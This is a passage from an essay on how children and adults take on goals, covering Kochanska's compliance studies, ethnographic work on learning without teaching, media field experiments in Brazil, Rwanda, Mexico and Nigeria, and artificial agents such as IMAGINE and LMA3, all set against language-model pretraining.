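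### After the mother leaves

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has done some of the most detailed work of this kind. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children from the age of 14 months, and 101 of them were still taking part at 45 months. At four ages, each child visited the laboratory with its mother. She asked the child to put away many toys that the researchers had spilled on the floor, and she forbade it to touch a shelf of very attractive toys within easy reach.

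Observers watched the recordings in 30-second segments and distinguished two ways of obeying. In *committed compliance*, the child adopts the mother's aim. For example, the child moves from one pile of toys to the next without a reminder, or looks at the shelf, says "no-no toys" and turns away. In *situational compliance*, the child cooperates only while the mother keeps up the pressure. The child may tidy half-heartedly, or stop touching the forbidden toys but soon hover near them again.

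Then the mother went next door. When the child was 33 months or older, she first asked the child to finish tidying, and observers watched what the child did for the next five minutes. At every age, the child also spent eight minutes near the forbidden toys with only a dull sorting task to do. After the first minute, an unfamiliar woman came in, played with three of the toys and left.

Children who had shown more committed compliance generally behaved better when alone. Of the 24 correlations between the two, 12 were significant, and the largest was 0.43, so one measure accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. None of the 24 correlations for situational compliance was significantly positive, and two were significantly negative. Kochanska and colleagues then averaged the scores over the years and adjusted for the child's sex and for how forcefully the mother exerted control.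 A child one standard deviation higher in committed compliance when tidying was 0.37 standard deviations higher in tidying when alone. For the forbidden toys, the figure was 0.26. Kochanska and Aksan, in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, had already found in another sample that committed but not situational compliance in toddlers predicted their conduct at preschool age.

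Situational compliance may still be useful, since children might have to obey reluctantly before they can obey willingly. *From compliance to self‐regulation*, which draws on 1,364 children, describes self-regulation as progressing from situational to committed compliance. This fits the girl who first offers tea because her mother tells her to, and later does it with enthusiasm.

Self-control and fearfulness could also explain the results for the forbidden toys. Children who were good at holding back in unrelated games, such as waiting to unwrap a present, also showed more committed compliance near the shelf, so they may simply have had more self-control in general. Fearful children also did better there. Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, review three long-term studies of about 100 families each and report that fearful children feel more anxious when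 they break a rule, which makes them more likely to keep rules when nobody is watching. Such a child may leave the toys alone for much the same reason that the man with the rice keeps insisting. Fearfulness was unrelated to willing tidying, and self-control was only weakly related to it, so the tidying results are better evidence that the children had adopted their mothers' aim.

Offering tea is also more like tidying than like leaving a shelf alone. The difference matters because a child's willingness to tidy was almost unrelated to its willingness to leave the shelf alone. By 45 months, the children showed committed compliance in 85% of the segments near the shelf but in only 29% of the tidying segments. Kochanska and Aksan regard a willing attitude towards parents as a stable trait, but these figures suggest that children take on some of their parents' aims well before others.

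The children were alone during the test, but their mothers had just repeated the prohibition or asked them to finish the job, and the room and toys were the same as before. The test therefore covers only part of the definition of an internalized goal, which has to guide behavior in new situations without a prompt. A little evidence suggests that children's willingness to comply carried over to other people. At 33 months, those who showed more committed compliance with their mothers were also more willing to cooperate with the experimenter (a correlation of 0.23).

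Kim and Kochanska, in *Evidence for Childhood Origins of Conscientiousness*, followed children from 102 other families to age 14, when 73 still had data. Toddlers with better self-control showed more committed, or willing, compliance between the ages of four and a half and six and a half, and their parents later rated them as more conscientious. In the analysis of mothers, this compliance was linked to higher conscientiousness ratings only for children who had started with less self-control. The parents who gave the ratings had also made the earlier demands, so they may have rated children who complied willingly too generously.

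Laurin and Joussemet (2017) point out that "autonomous" in this research means that toddlers can regulate themselves without a parent's help or supervision. By that definition, a child who eagerly accepts whatever her mother wants would score very well. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis, treats some resistance to parents as a sign of developing autonomy. Kochanska's coding might well rate a child who asked why guests need three offers, and held back until she got an answer, as less committed than her obedient brother.

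### A relationship that works both ways

In Kochanska's account, children's willingness comes from a *mutually responsive orientation*, her term for a close relationship in which parent and child respond to each other and enjoy each other's company. *Mutually Responsive Orientation between Mothers and Their Young Children* (1997) measured it by combining the cooperation and good feeling mother and child shared in everyday activities. In a later version of the measure, observers rated 17 items from 1 to 5 while families had a snack, bathed and dressed the baby or opened a present together. According to *Assessing the parent–infant relationship*, the items covered coordinated routines, communication, cooperation and emotional atmosphere.

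Kochanska, Bendel‐Stenzel and colleagues (2024), in *Early relational origins of Theory of Mind*, rated the parent's responsiveness to the child and the child's responsiveness to the parent separately. They also counted the half-minute intervals in which both were in a good mood. The laboratory experiments on babbling varied only the adult's replies, but this measure also includes the child's responsiveness. In a study that began with 200 families, children with a more responsive relationship at three were better at four and a half at working out what someone with a false belief would think or do (the correlations were 0.30 for mothers and 0.34 for fathers). A host needs some of this skill to tell a guest's polite refusal from a sincere one.

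Such relationships also predict conduct. Kochanska and Murray (2000), in *Mother-Child Mutually Responsive Orientation and Conscience Development*, assessed 83 children at early school age, partly by observing how they behaved alone and with other children. Children who had more responsive relationships with their mothers as toddlers and preschoolers did better on these assessments, even after the study controlled for earlier differences in conscience.

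It is less clear how the relationship has this effect. Kochanska, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Pathways to conscience*, found that it affected later conduct by making children enjoy their mothers' company and comply more willingly. Once these were taken into account, mothers' use of force didn't explain the link. But Kochanska, Aksan and colleagues (2008), in *Mother-Child and Father-Child Mutually Responsive Orientation in the First 2 Years*, studied 102 families and found that mothers' reduced use of force accounted for the whole link with internalization. None of the proposed mechanisms held for fathers.

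The effect may also differ between children. Kochanska and Aksan report that gentle discipline predicted good conduct mainly in fearful children, while a secure or responsive relationship with a parent predicted it mainly in fearless ones. They suggest that a gentle rebuke hardly troubles fearless children, who need another reason to care what their parents want. If they are right, a warm relationship gives some children a motive that a well-explained rule would not.

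These findings are all correlational, so the direction of influence is uncertain. An easy baby may make its parents more responsive. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Interparental mutually responsive orientation during pregnancy impacts toddler socioemotional development* found that couples who were more responsive to each other before the birth were more responsive to the baby afterwards. But shared genes could also play a part. Kim and Kochanska included only families with a biological child, so a patient mother may have given her child both a responsive upbringing and a patient disposition.

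An experiment can remove this problem, because random assignment spreads genetic differences across the groups. Kochanska, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Promoting Toddlers' Positive Social-Emotional Outcomes in Low-Income Families*, assigned 185 mothers of toddlers to one of two kinds of play. Mothers in one group learned to follow the child's lead, pay attention and give praise, and to avoid questions, commands, criticism and teaching. The others played as usual. Both groups attended eight observed sessions and played at home for about ten weeks.

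Children in both groups became more cooperative, but at first the gain was larger with ordinary play (0.58 standard deviations against 0.31). Children whose mothers followed their lead kept improving over the next six months, and by the end the two groups scored about the same. In an unrelated study of 102 better-off families without arranged play sessions, children of similar ages hardly changed. Playing together may have helped, though families weren't randomly assigned between the two studies and the children in the trial had also had more practice at being observed. The trial gives little support to the idea that following the child's lead is the important part. It also measured cooperation only while the mother was present, so it doesn't test whether her responsiveness leads a child to follow her rules when alone.

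### Growing up with few lessons

The mothers in Kochanska's studies told their children what to do. Anthropologists have described many communities where adults do this much less, and children still grow up to want roughly what their elders want.

The psychologist Barbara Rogoff calls one way children learn at home and in their communities *Learning by Observing and Pitching In*. *Resilient Cultural Practices in Mexican Immigrant Families* explains that in many communities of Indigenous heritage in the Americas, children are present at family and community activities from an early age, and adults expect them to watch and then help when they are ready. Middle-class children more often spend their time on activities designed for children, which are supposed to prepare them to contribute later. In a household of the first kind, a seven-year-old girl might carry tea to visitors because she has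 watched her cousins do it and help is needed. Her mistakes affect other people, since an uncle she misses goes without tea.

Children in these communities also seem to be better at learning from activities that aren't directed at them. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* describes an experiment in which Rogoff's team gave children aged 5 to 11 a toy and told them to wait during a demonstration. Guatemalan children of Indigenous heritage followed the demonstration better than Euro-American children did. *Attention Paid by Children of Rural Mapuche, Urban Mapuche and Non-Indigenous Chilean Backgrounds* connects this kind of attention with children's wish to cooperate and with the responsibility their families give them. A child who expects to do a job soon has a good reason to watch how others do it.

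In *Teaching*, the anthropologist David Lancy argues that teaching, as people now understand the word, is very rare across history and cultures, and that it appears to be unnecessary for transmitting culture or socializing children. In *Ethnographic Perspectives on Culture Acquisition*, Lancy (2016) cites Rogoff's 1,708 observations of nine-year-olds among the Highland Maya. Local observers could identify only six of them as occasions of teaching.

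How rare teaching is depends on what counts as teaching. Boyette and Hewlett, reviewing research on hunter-gatherers, find that teaching is rare or absent in some studies and one of several ways that children learn in others. They regard these findings as complementary and note that researchers disagree about the definition of teaching. The mother's glance in the hall isn't teaching if the word means a lesson with an explanation, but it is if teaching means changing one's own behaviour so that someone else will learn. Handing a toddler a cup that won't break also counts under the second definition. Lancy also takes a side in a wider argument about child-rearing. In an essay for Let Grow, an organization that campaigns for children's independence, he uses the ethnographic record to support the claim that much "proper" modern child-rearing may be harmful.

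Lew-Levy et al. (2017) conclude that hunter-gatherer children learn many of their norms from other children, and suggest that adults may teach autonomy by not interfering. A child who decides for herself when to help gets at least some practice in governing her own conduct, which is closer to full autonomy than obeying without supervision.

The ethnographic record is less informative about internalization. It shows children doing what their community expects, but usually among people who would notice if they didn't. Nobody in these studies tests whether the children still do it when left alone. Interviews help a little. In *Family Assistance Experiences of Adolescents in Marriage Immigrant Families*, teenagers described their chores as somewhat annoying but saw helping as a natural responsibility and as practice for adult life. This resembles identification in self-determination theory. But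 those teenagers had also had some teaching. One recalled vacuuming the wrong way until their father demonstrated the right way.

### Infants whom few people address

Language allows a more precise test, because researchers can count the words children hear. Tseltal Maya mothers in Mexico carry their infants on their backs for much of the first year and rarely speak to them. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* reports an estimate that Tseltal children under three hear 3.63 minutes of speech an hour addressed to them and 21 minutes addressed to other people. Another study counted 55 utterances an hour addressed to toddlers in a Yucatec Maya community, compared with 605 in Chicago. The Tseltal infants still understood many words. Laboratory research had found that two-year-olds can learn words by overhearing, and the Tseltal result extends that finding to much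 younger children.

Other researchers give speech addressed to children a larger role. *Input to the Language Learning Infant* describes it as apparently the best predictor of language learning, but notes that most of the evidence comes from child-centred Western cultures. *Child-caregiver interaction in two remote Indigenous Australian communities* lists reports, from Kenya to Samoa, of infants whom adults rarely address, but notes that very little research describes what adults do say to them. It also mentions a suggestion that children who get little direct speech may start talking relatively late.

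Counts of how much people talk to children are open to dispute, because an outsider might not recognize when speech is addressed to a child. *English-Speaking Adults' Labeling of Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Across Languages* reports that Canadian listeners without training could distinguish speech to children from speech to adults in Farsi, but only trained listeners could do so in Tseltal.

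A few minutes an hour of speech addressed to children may be enough for them to learn goals, even if it is too little to explain how they learn a vocabulary. A mother needs only a second to say "not with that hand" when her son passes a guest the bread. Some evidence suggests that Tseltal caregivers who speak to infants do so mainly to control them, so the little speech those infants receive may be unusually rich in rules.

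### Taking part without a tutor

Ethnographic evidence shows that children can take part in an activity without getting much help, although Vygotsky's followers usually treat the two as a single process, since the child takes part with someone who helps. A girl who carries cups because the family needs them may get hardly any of the scaffolding that the girl at the door had from her mother. But people still respond to what she does, and what she does next depends on their responses. When her uncle holds out his empty hands, he isn't trying to teach her, but she learns that she hasn't given him a cup.

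Scaffolding can also occur with little participation in the practice itself. A tutor could drill a boy on the rule of three offers, giving fewer hints each time, until he answered perfectly. The tutor would have responded to him and fitted the help to what he could do, but no guest would have depended on his answers.

If children can take on their community's goals without much instruction, proposals that build on Vygotsky, such as Colas and colleagues' plan for artificial agents, may include more instruction than is needed. A developer might do better to give an agent a real job among people who notice its mistakes than to give it a patient tutor. This objection applies to the tutor and not to Vygotsky's claim that development begins between people, because in his example of pointing, the baby needs only a mother who brings what it reaches for.

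A Vygotskian could reply that observers miss the help children get. Someone chose the seven-year-old rather than the toddler to carry hot tea, and perhaps filled the cups only halfway. This is a reasonable point about particular households, but if every sensible division of labour counts as scaffolding, the theory no longer makes any predictions about tutors that ethnographic evidence could contradict.

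The evidence doesn't show that scaffolding is useless. Children may learn harder standards, or learn them sooner, with help adjusted to what they can already do. The mothers who followed their children's lead had been told not to teach, and their children ended up about as cooperative as the others, but learning to cooperate with one's mother is easier than learning when a guest who says no means it. The communities Rogoff and Lancy describe also differ from middle-class America in much besides the amount of teaching, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of teaching.

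Children who learn without tutors still learn very differently from a language model in pretraining. They overhear a great deal, but they also see what the speakers are doing, belong to the household for years, and have work to do in it. Evidence that children don't need tutors therefore doesn't show that a learner could pick up a culture's goals from text alone.

No child in any community learns only from records. In *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu reply to a proposal that infants' early helplessness works like an AI model's pretraining, letting them absorb patterns before they can act on them. They argue that babies act from the start. Newborns seek eye contact, within weeks babies cry to get a particular response, and between two and five months they begin making sounds to get adults to reply. Zettersten and her colleagues also note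 that babies who walk earlier tend to talk earlier, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a longer period of only absorbing patterns were an advantage. Even a Tseltal infant whom nobody has spoken to all morning can cry, and the mother carrying her on her back will adjust her position.

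## Field experiments with radio and television

Soap opera viewers are in some ways closer to a language model in pretraining than any child is. They all get the same episodes, the characters can't hear them, and the next episode doesn't change if a viewer misunderstood the last one. Broadcasting is therefore the closest thing in ordinary human life to absorbing goals from text. It also lets researchers compare groups, since television reaches some towns years before others, and researchers can play different dramas in different villages. The outcomes can be important, such as how many children people have.

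### Small families on the screen

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never tried to limit births, and for a time it banned advertising for contraceptives. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television set rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most Brazilians watched the soap operas, or *novelas*, of one network, Rede Globo. Families in the novelas were much smaller than viewers' families. In 115 Globo novelas, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

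La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used the fact that Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years. In census data from 1970 to 1991 for 3,475 areas, they found that women had fewer children where the signal had arrived. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, which is about 6% of the average chance and roughly the effect of two more years of schooling. The effect was stronger among poorer and less educated women. It was insignificant below the age of 25 and largest between 35 and 44, so women apparently stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

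Nobody assigned Globo's signal at random, so the network might have expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. La Ferrara and colleagues give good evidence against this. Governments handed out television licences largely as political favours, fertility in an area did not fall until Globo arrived, and Globo's presence in neighbouring areas had no effect on local births.

It is harder to show that the novelas themselves, and not just television, had an effect. Parents within reach of the signal were more likely to name their children after characters in that year's novelas. Births fell more after novelas about people rising in society, and among women close in age to the heroines. The arrival of a second network, which showed mostly Mexican and American programmes, made no significant difference, although a second network may add less than a first. La Ferrara and colleagues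 call this evidence suggestive. The published version, *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012), again concludes that the novelas themselves affected people's choices.

Globo was not campaigning for small families, but viewers seem to have picked up that aim, or the courage to act on it, from the background of stories about love and money. A model might similarly learn a standard of hospitality from novels about something else. Whether to have a fourth child is a private decision with lasting consequences, so it is better evidence of a person's goals than a questionnaire answer.

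But the study compares places rather than individual viewers. A woman who never watched a novela may have had fewer children because her neighbours watched them and changed how they talked about large families. Another may have wanted to stop at two all along, and learned from television that a respectable woman could. Researchers can't use the census to distinguish these women from one who watched novelas and came to want fewer children because of them.

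### A reconciliation drama in Rwanda

In 1994, a Rwandan radio station encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority, and the genocide that year killed about three-quarters of them. Ten years later a charity, LaBenevolencija, used radio to help people live together again. Its soap opera *Musekeweya* (New Dawn) tells of two fictional communities that come into conflict when the government favours one of them. The richer community is attacked, and people flee. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. The drama never mentions Hutus or Tutsis, because the censors would not have allowed it.

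In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck reports testing the effects of New Dawn over a year in 12 communities, which she matched in pairs. She randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear New Dawn and the other to hear a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. In each community she selected 40 adults at random, 480 in all. Once a month her assistants played four 20-minute episodes on a portable stereo and shared drinks with the listeners. Both groups had the same kind of gathering, so only the programme differed.

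At the end, the researchers read out statements, and each person pointed to one of four circles to show how strongly they agreed. Seven statements expressed or contradicted beliefs that New Dawn taught, such as that mass violence grows out of small acts like spreading rumours, and that people can recover from trauma. New Dawn changed none of these beliefs in the intended direction, and its listeners were slightly less likely than the others to think that people recover from trauma.

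Five other statements concerned what Paluck calls *perceived social norms*, or listeners' sense of what people do and ought to do. New Dawn had the intended effect on four of them. Its listeners were more willing to let their children marry outside their group, to say that trusting people is not naive, to speak up when they disagreed with someone, and to talk about their own painful experiences. For someone with a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within the group, a year of New Dawn would have lowered that chance to roughly 40%.

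Their behavior also changed. At the farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and tapes, and quietly noted how people decided to share them. In the communities that had heard the health drama, someone would usually propose giving everything to the local authority, and the rest would agree. Researchers counted one dissenting opinion across those six communities and seven across the six that had heard New Dawn. The totals were the same for remarks about the group's ability to cooperate. These numbers are small, but few people at the party would have thought they were being tested.

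Paluck concludes that a campaign against prejudice may do better to target norms than personal beliefs. This is probably right about New Dawn, although the statements don't separate the two very clearly. Most of the "belief" statements are about how the world works. Four of the "norm" statements are about how to act, and a woman who rejects "we should keep quiet" may be expressing her own conviction rather than reporting what her neighbours think. The only norm statement that just describes other people is "There is mistrust in my community", and New Dawn didn't change how people answered it. So the results could also mean that listeners changed their views about what to do but kept their theories about violence and trauma.

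They had reasons to keep those theories. Many had seen the violence, and one said that "it fell upon us like a sudden rain", which contradicts the lesson that violence builds up slowly. Agreement with some beliefs was also so high that even a very persuasive drama could hardly have raised it. For example, both groups' agreement that intermarriage contributes to peace was about 3.6 on a scale of 4.

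The discussion groups give some support to Paluck's reading. Listeners to both dramas said that marriages between groups can bring peace. In 27% of their comments, New Dawn listeners said this was because such marriages set an example or change what others accept, compared with 5.7% in the other groups. New Dawn seems to have drawn people's attention to how others respond to a marriage. Some health drama listeners who had privately admitted to mistrust in their community denied it in front of their neighbours. New Dawn listeners did this much less.

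### What the neighbours have heard

Paluck's listeners laughed, called out advice to the characters and argued about the plot, so each of them learned both the story and how the others reacted to it. Paluck thinks this may have been essential, but her experiment can't show whether it was, because everyone listened in a group. In a small town in Oaxaca, Mexico, Eric Arias played a drama both to people who knew that others were listening and to people who did not.

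*How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias, 2019) describes an experiment with a soap opera in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people. Arias produced the 57-minute drama, about a local couple whose marriage turns violent, with UNESCO and a local organization. A loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall broadcast it on a Saturday in 2013, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching part of the town. Within earshot, Arias invited some randomly chosen households to listen together at the town hall. Out of earshot, he gave some households the drama on a CD and presented it as a private preview, so that they would not think their neighbours had it too. The other households out of earshot received nothing and served as the comparison group.

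Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people. The table gives the differences from the comparison group, adjusted for age, sex, schooling and distance from the town hall. Differences on the first two questions are in standard deviations (SD).

| | Thinks the community sees violence against women as a serious problem | Says that such violence happens in the town | Would step in or call the police | Signed a petition for a support group |
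|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited to listen together (96 people) | +0.63 SD | +0.29 SD | +14 points | +16 points |
| Within earshot, not invited (82 people) | +0.43 SD | +0.42 SD | +10 points | +1 point |
| Private CD (59 people) | −0.14 SD | −0.10 SD | −4 points | −3 points |

None of the differences for the CD was statistically significant, even though every household that received one listened to it. Only about one in four of the households invited to the town hall went, and the others could hear the loudspeaker from home. They knew from the invitation that other people would be listening, and that may have been enough to influence them.

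Arias favours *common knowledge* as the explanation. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when people want to do something only if enough others will go along. Suppose that hosts in a town all privately find the third offer of tea tiresome, but each believes that guests expect it. (Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*.) Suppose also that a host who stops after two offers gains one unit of ease if the guest finds this considerate, and loses three units of standing if the guest finds it stingy. If *p* is the chance that the guest approves, stopping is worthwhile only when *p* > 3(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 3/4.

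A leaflet delivered to the host's home may fully convince him that two offers are plenty. But it gives him no reason to think his guests have changed their minds, so *p* stays the same and he keeps offering. If someone reads the leaflet aloud at a wedding, the host knows that his guests heard it and that they know he did, and *p* may rise past the threshold. It could rise even if the leaflet's argument were weak or everybody already accepted it, so publicity can matter more than content.

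The characters in the script called beating women wrong and also said that the citizens of Quialana believe it is wrong. The people with the CD therefore heard a statement about the norm and still didn't change their view of it. A text can state what everybody thinks without giving the reader much reason to believe the statement.

The design has weaknesses, though. Arias randomized the invitations and the CDs, but hills determined which homes could hear the broadcast, so the comparison between public and private listening is also a comparison between two parts of town. Household records showed no notable differences between the two parts, and the results held when he looked only at homes within 300 metres of the town hall. The CD group was small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. Arias acknowledges that people may also have become more willing to give interviewers the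 approved answer without behaving any differently at home.

One result ran against the aim of the broadcast. The people Arias invited to the town hall were more pessimistic than those with the CD about whether the next generation of men would treat women better. He suggests that the public broadcast may have made it clear both that the town condemned the violence and that the violence was common.

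### When private persuasion is enough

*Silence Begets Violence* (2018) describes a campaign of video dramas in Uganda that told villagers violence against women is common and encouraged them to speak out about it. The problem is like the host's, since a witness who expects neighbours to disbelieve and punish an accuser will keep quiet whatever she thinks of the violence. The researchers compared the dramas with a placebo campaign in a trial that covered 5,534 people in 110 villages, according to J-PAL's *A Mass Media Intervention to Reduce Violence Against Women in Rural Uganda*. Norms shifted away from punishing people who report violence, and *Silence Begets Violence* also reports a major reduction in the violence itself.

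The other trial tested *MTV Shuga*, a television drama for young people about sex and HIV. Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco published its main results separately, based on about 5,000 young viewers in urban Nigeria. Eight months later, those who had seen the series were about twice as likely as the control group to have had an HIV test, and the women among them had fewer sexually transmitted infections. Strengthening the show's message about social norms for some viewers made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that the series had worked mainly by persuading individuals.

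The series also had a sub-plot about domestic violence. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco (2019), in *Entertainment, Education, and Attitudes Toward Domestic Violence*, report that after eight months the men who had watched were 21% less likely than men in the control group to justify domestic violence. Attitudes improved among viewers who remembered the characters in that plot, but not among those who identified with them. The researchers didn't assign who would remember the characters, and people who already cared about the subject may have remembered them better. Still, the finding goes against the popular idea that stories change people by getting them to identify with the hero.

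A person can take an HIV test without anyone else knowing, so the neighbours' views matter less than they do when someone intervenes in a quarrel next door. This may explain why private persuasion was enough in Nigeria but not in Quialana. Arias suspects that private persuasion works better on less sensitive subjects. If so, common knowledge is important for goals that depend on what other people will do in return, such as hospitality, but a person could take up a private goal, such as reading a chapter every evening, without it.

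The most thorough review of such experiments, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), gives norms a smaller role than Paluck or Arias does. It combined 77 experiments with film, television and radio stories, found by searching work from 2009 to 2020. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, attitudes by 0.28 and behaviour by 0.21. Perceived norms moved by only 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.30. Taken at face value, this is the reverse of the pattern in Rwanda.

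But only eight of the experiments measured norms, so the estimate is very imprecise. Nearly half of the findings came from laboratories, where people have less reason to care who else has seen the film. Field experiments found smaller effects (0.11) than laboratory ones (0.32), and the interval for the field experiments includes zero. It seems fair to conclude that stories often change what people think about the story's particular subject, but that they can do this without changing perceived norms and usually don't change them. Rahmani and colleagues also found few experiments in which a story changed people's values more broadly.

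They also compared stories with plain messages that carried the same information. Stories did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. This would matter a great deal to a broadcaster but not to a model in pretraining, which doesn't choose its training data.

### Following a norm without sharing the belief

Paluck's distinction between norms and beliefs matters for whether the villagers internalized a goal. When they argued over the stereo, they did something New Dawn had never shown them, and nobody had asked them to disagree. In those respects their goal looks internalized. But the whole community was watching. If a man dissents because he now thinks his neighbours accept dissent, his conduct depends on an audience, even if only an imagined one. He may fall silent in the next village, where he has no such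 impression.

Someone could follow a norm in this way for years. The man with the rice has at least internalized his grandmother's rule. The man with the stereo may not have done even that, because he would stop following the norm as soon as he learned that he had misjudged his neighbours. In self-determination theory, his behaviour would be close to external regulation, with the community in place of the mother in the hall.

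A person's goal can also come before the change in the perceived norm. Rwandan culture discourages dissent, and Paluck cites a proverb that advises the weak to rest calmly and cross their arms. Some listeners may have long wanted to speak up and learned from New Dawn only that they could. For them, the change in the perceived norm removed an obstacle to acting on that goal. Brazilian women who already wanted two children, and hosts who are tired of the third offer, would be in the same position. A broadcast that changed only their view of other people would bring their conduct closer to what they want.

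Telling these two listeners apart would take a test in which people act unobserved, or among strangers who hold the old norm, and none of these broadcasting studies includes one. The decline in births in Brazil comes closest because it reflects many private decisions, but neighbours can still see how many children a family has.

Perceived norms can also lead people to act against their own values. Paluck cites research on the 1994 genocide which found that many killers did not act out of personal prejudice. Authorities, peers and the radio, among other factors, made killing seem proper and necessary. People who take their standards from what others seem to approve of will behave badly when others approve of bad behaviour. If they have also accepted the reasons for a standard, they have grounds to resist when the approval changes. This is a reason to want beliefs to change along with norms,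 even if norms are easier to change.

Beliefs might change later, because people who find themselves speaking up may come to think it is right. Paluck mentions psychological theories that predict this. Her listeners also discussed the drama with people outside the experiment, which could help the new norms last. But she questioned them only at the end of the year of listening, so her results can't show whether their beliefs changed later or the norms lasted.

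### An audience with company

None of the people in these studies learned from a broadcast alone. They were adults or adolescents who, like Faraday, had grown up in families, and they still lived among people who responded to them. After each session in Rwanda, listeners spent an average of 63% of their remaining time together talking about the drama. Even the Mexican households with a private CD often listened as a family. Broadcasting removes the exchange between teacher and learner, but learners make up for some of it by talking to each other. In Rwanda, for example, listeners could correct each other's misunderstandings of the story.

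The audiences also knew nearly all of the goals already. Paluck suggests that New Dawn may have succeeded with dissent and marriage because it strengthened ideas already present in Rwanda, where people had once celebrated marriages between groups. A year of the drama was about 16 hours long, which may be enough to change how people regard a familiar goal but is very little time to learn a new one. Pretraining has to teach a model all the goals in its corpus from scratch, so the effects of broadcasts on people who already have a culture are weak evidence about whether it can do so.

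The studies also don't follow the effects for long. Arias interviewed people within days, and the Nigerian trial measured effects after eight months. Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between effects measured immediately and those measured later, but the two came from different experiments. Almost all the studies that questioned people both soon after the story and much later found that its effects had shrunk. Brazil is the only case here that covers decades, but the novelas stayed on the air throughout. A family that watched Globo for 20 years was regularly reminded of the goal, so its smaller size doesn't show how much of the goal would have remained if the broadcasts had stopped.

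## Experiments with artificial agents taught by partners or by text

Paluck's listeners in Rwanda already knew most of the goals they heard about on the radio, as would almost anyone old enough to follow a drama. An artificial agent can start with no culture. Researchers can also give it a partner, take the partner away, and repeat its training with one detail changed, which nobody could do with a child. The drawback is that the partner is almost always another program rather than a person.

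### A partner who describes

IMAGINE, the system that forms new goals by recombining descriptions of old ones, begins without any language. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) put it in a flat simulated world and gave it control of a hand. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 kinds, such as dogs, cacti and sofas. The hand can move, grasp objects, and make animals grow by bringing them food or water. Plants grow only if it brings them water. The agent receives no points from this world.

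The agent starts each round by choosing a goal in the form of a sentence, such as "grow red cat". A partner, a hand-written program standing in for a parent, then sets out the objects the goal requires, along with some others. After the agent acts, the partner describes what happened in short sentences, whether or not the agent intended it. The agent adds these sentences to its stock of possible goals. It also uses them to train an internal model to predict whether a scene fits a sentence, and it practises with the model's output as its reward.

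The agent invents new goals by substituting words in sentences it has heard. If it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable, so "grasp green tree" gives it "grow green tree". The partner never mentions growing plants. Agents that tried to grow plants initially brought them food as often as water, as they would for animals. With practice they brought more water, because their internal reward function rewarded them only when the plant grew. On goals the partner had never described, agents that could invent goals succeeded 76% of the time, against 51% for agents that couldn't. Fewer than half of the invented goals were possible, and the impossible ones included growing furniture.

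The partner conveys the culture through what it chooses to mention and the words it uses. The culture is very limited, with three verbs and 256 achievable goals, and engineers wrote all of it.

Colas and colleagues also varied how often the partner was present. When the partner was present in a random tenth of the rounds, agents that could invent goals did about as well on new goals as non-inventing agents whose partner was always present. When the partner was present for the first tenth of the rounds and then left for good, the inventing agents did significantly better than that same comparison group. This second condition is a cleaner test of internalization than Kochanska's forbidden shelf, because the agent had nobody to prompt, watch or reward it for nine-tenths of the rounds. It went on pursuing the goals it had learned and inventing more, but its designers had built it to do nothing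 else. It picks at random from the goals it knows and cannot judge that one, such as growing a cat, is not worth pursuing, so its goals are not autonomous.

The experiment had no text-only condition, in which an agent would receive the same sentences without the scenes, as a language model does. Another agent could have received sentences and scenes from someone else's play. Comparing the three would show whether it matters that the descriptions are about the learner's own actions.

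### A language model in the partner's place

A partner programmed by hand can describe only what its programmer foresaw. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) therefore used ChatGPT as the partner in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*. Their agent, LMA3, acts in a text-only kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. In each attempt, it takes 25 steps, choosing commands such as picking up the knife or opening the fridge.

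ChatGPT has three tasks in LMA3. As a *relabeller*, it reads the record of an attempt and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, including ones it wasn't pursuing. For example, an agent exploring the kitchen may learn that it has sliced a potato or hidden an object. As a *judge*, ChatGPT decides from the record whether the agent reached a given goal, and this decision is the reward. As a *goal generator*, it receives the latest attempt and a list of up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, then proposes a more ambitious goal and breaks it into two to four steps from the list. ChatGPT starts generating goals only after 4,000 attempts, during which the agent practises the simpler goals that the relabeller has found.

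The culture at all three points comes from ChatGPT's training. Colas and colleagues would have preferred to use people, but their algorithms need far too many attempts for anyone to sit through, so they use the model as a "crude" stand-in for human interests and common sense. They could also steer those interests by changing the written instructions. In one version, they replaced simple examples in the relabeller's instructions, such as roasting a white onion, with more elaborate ones, such as finding out whether there is anything on the key holder.

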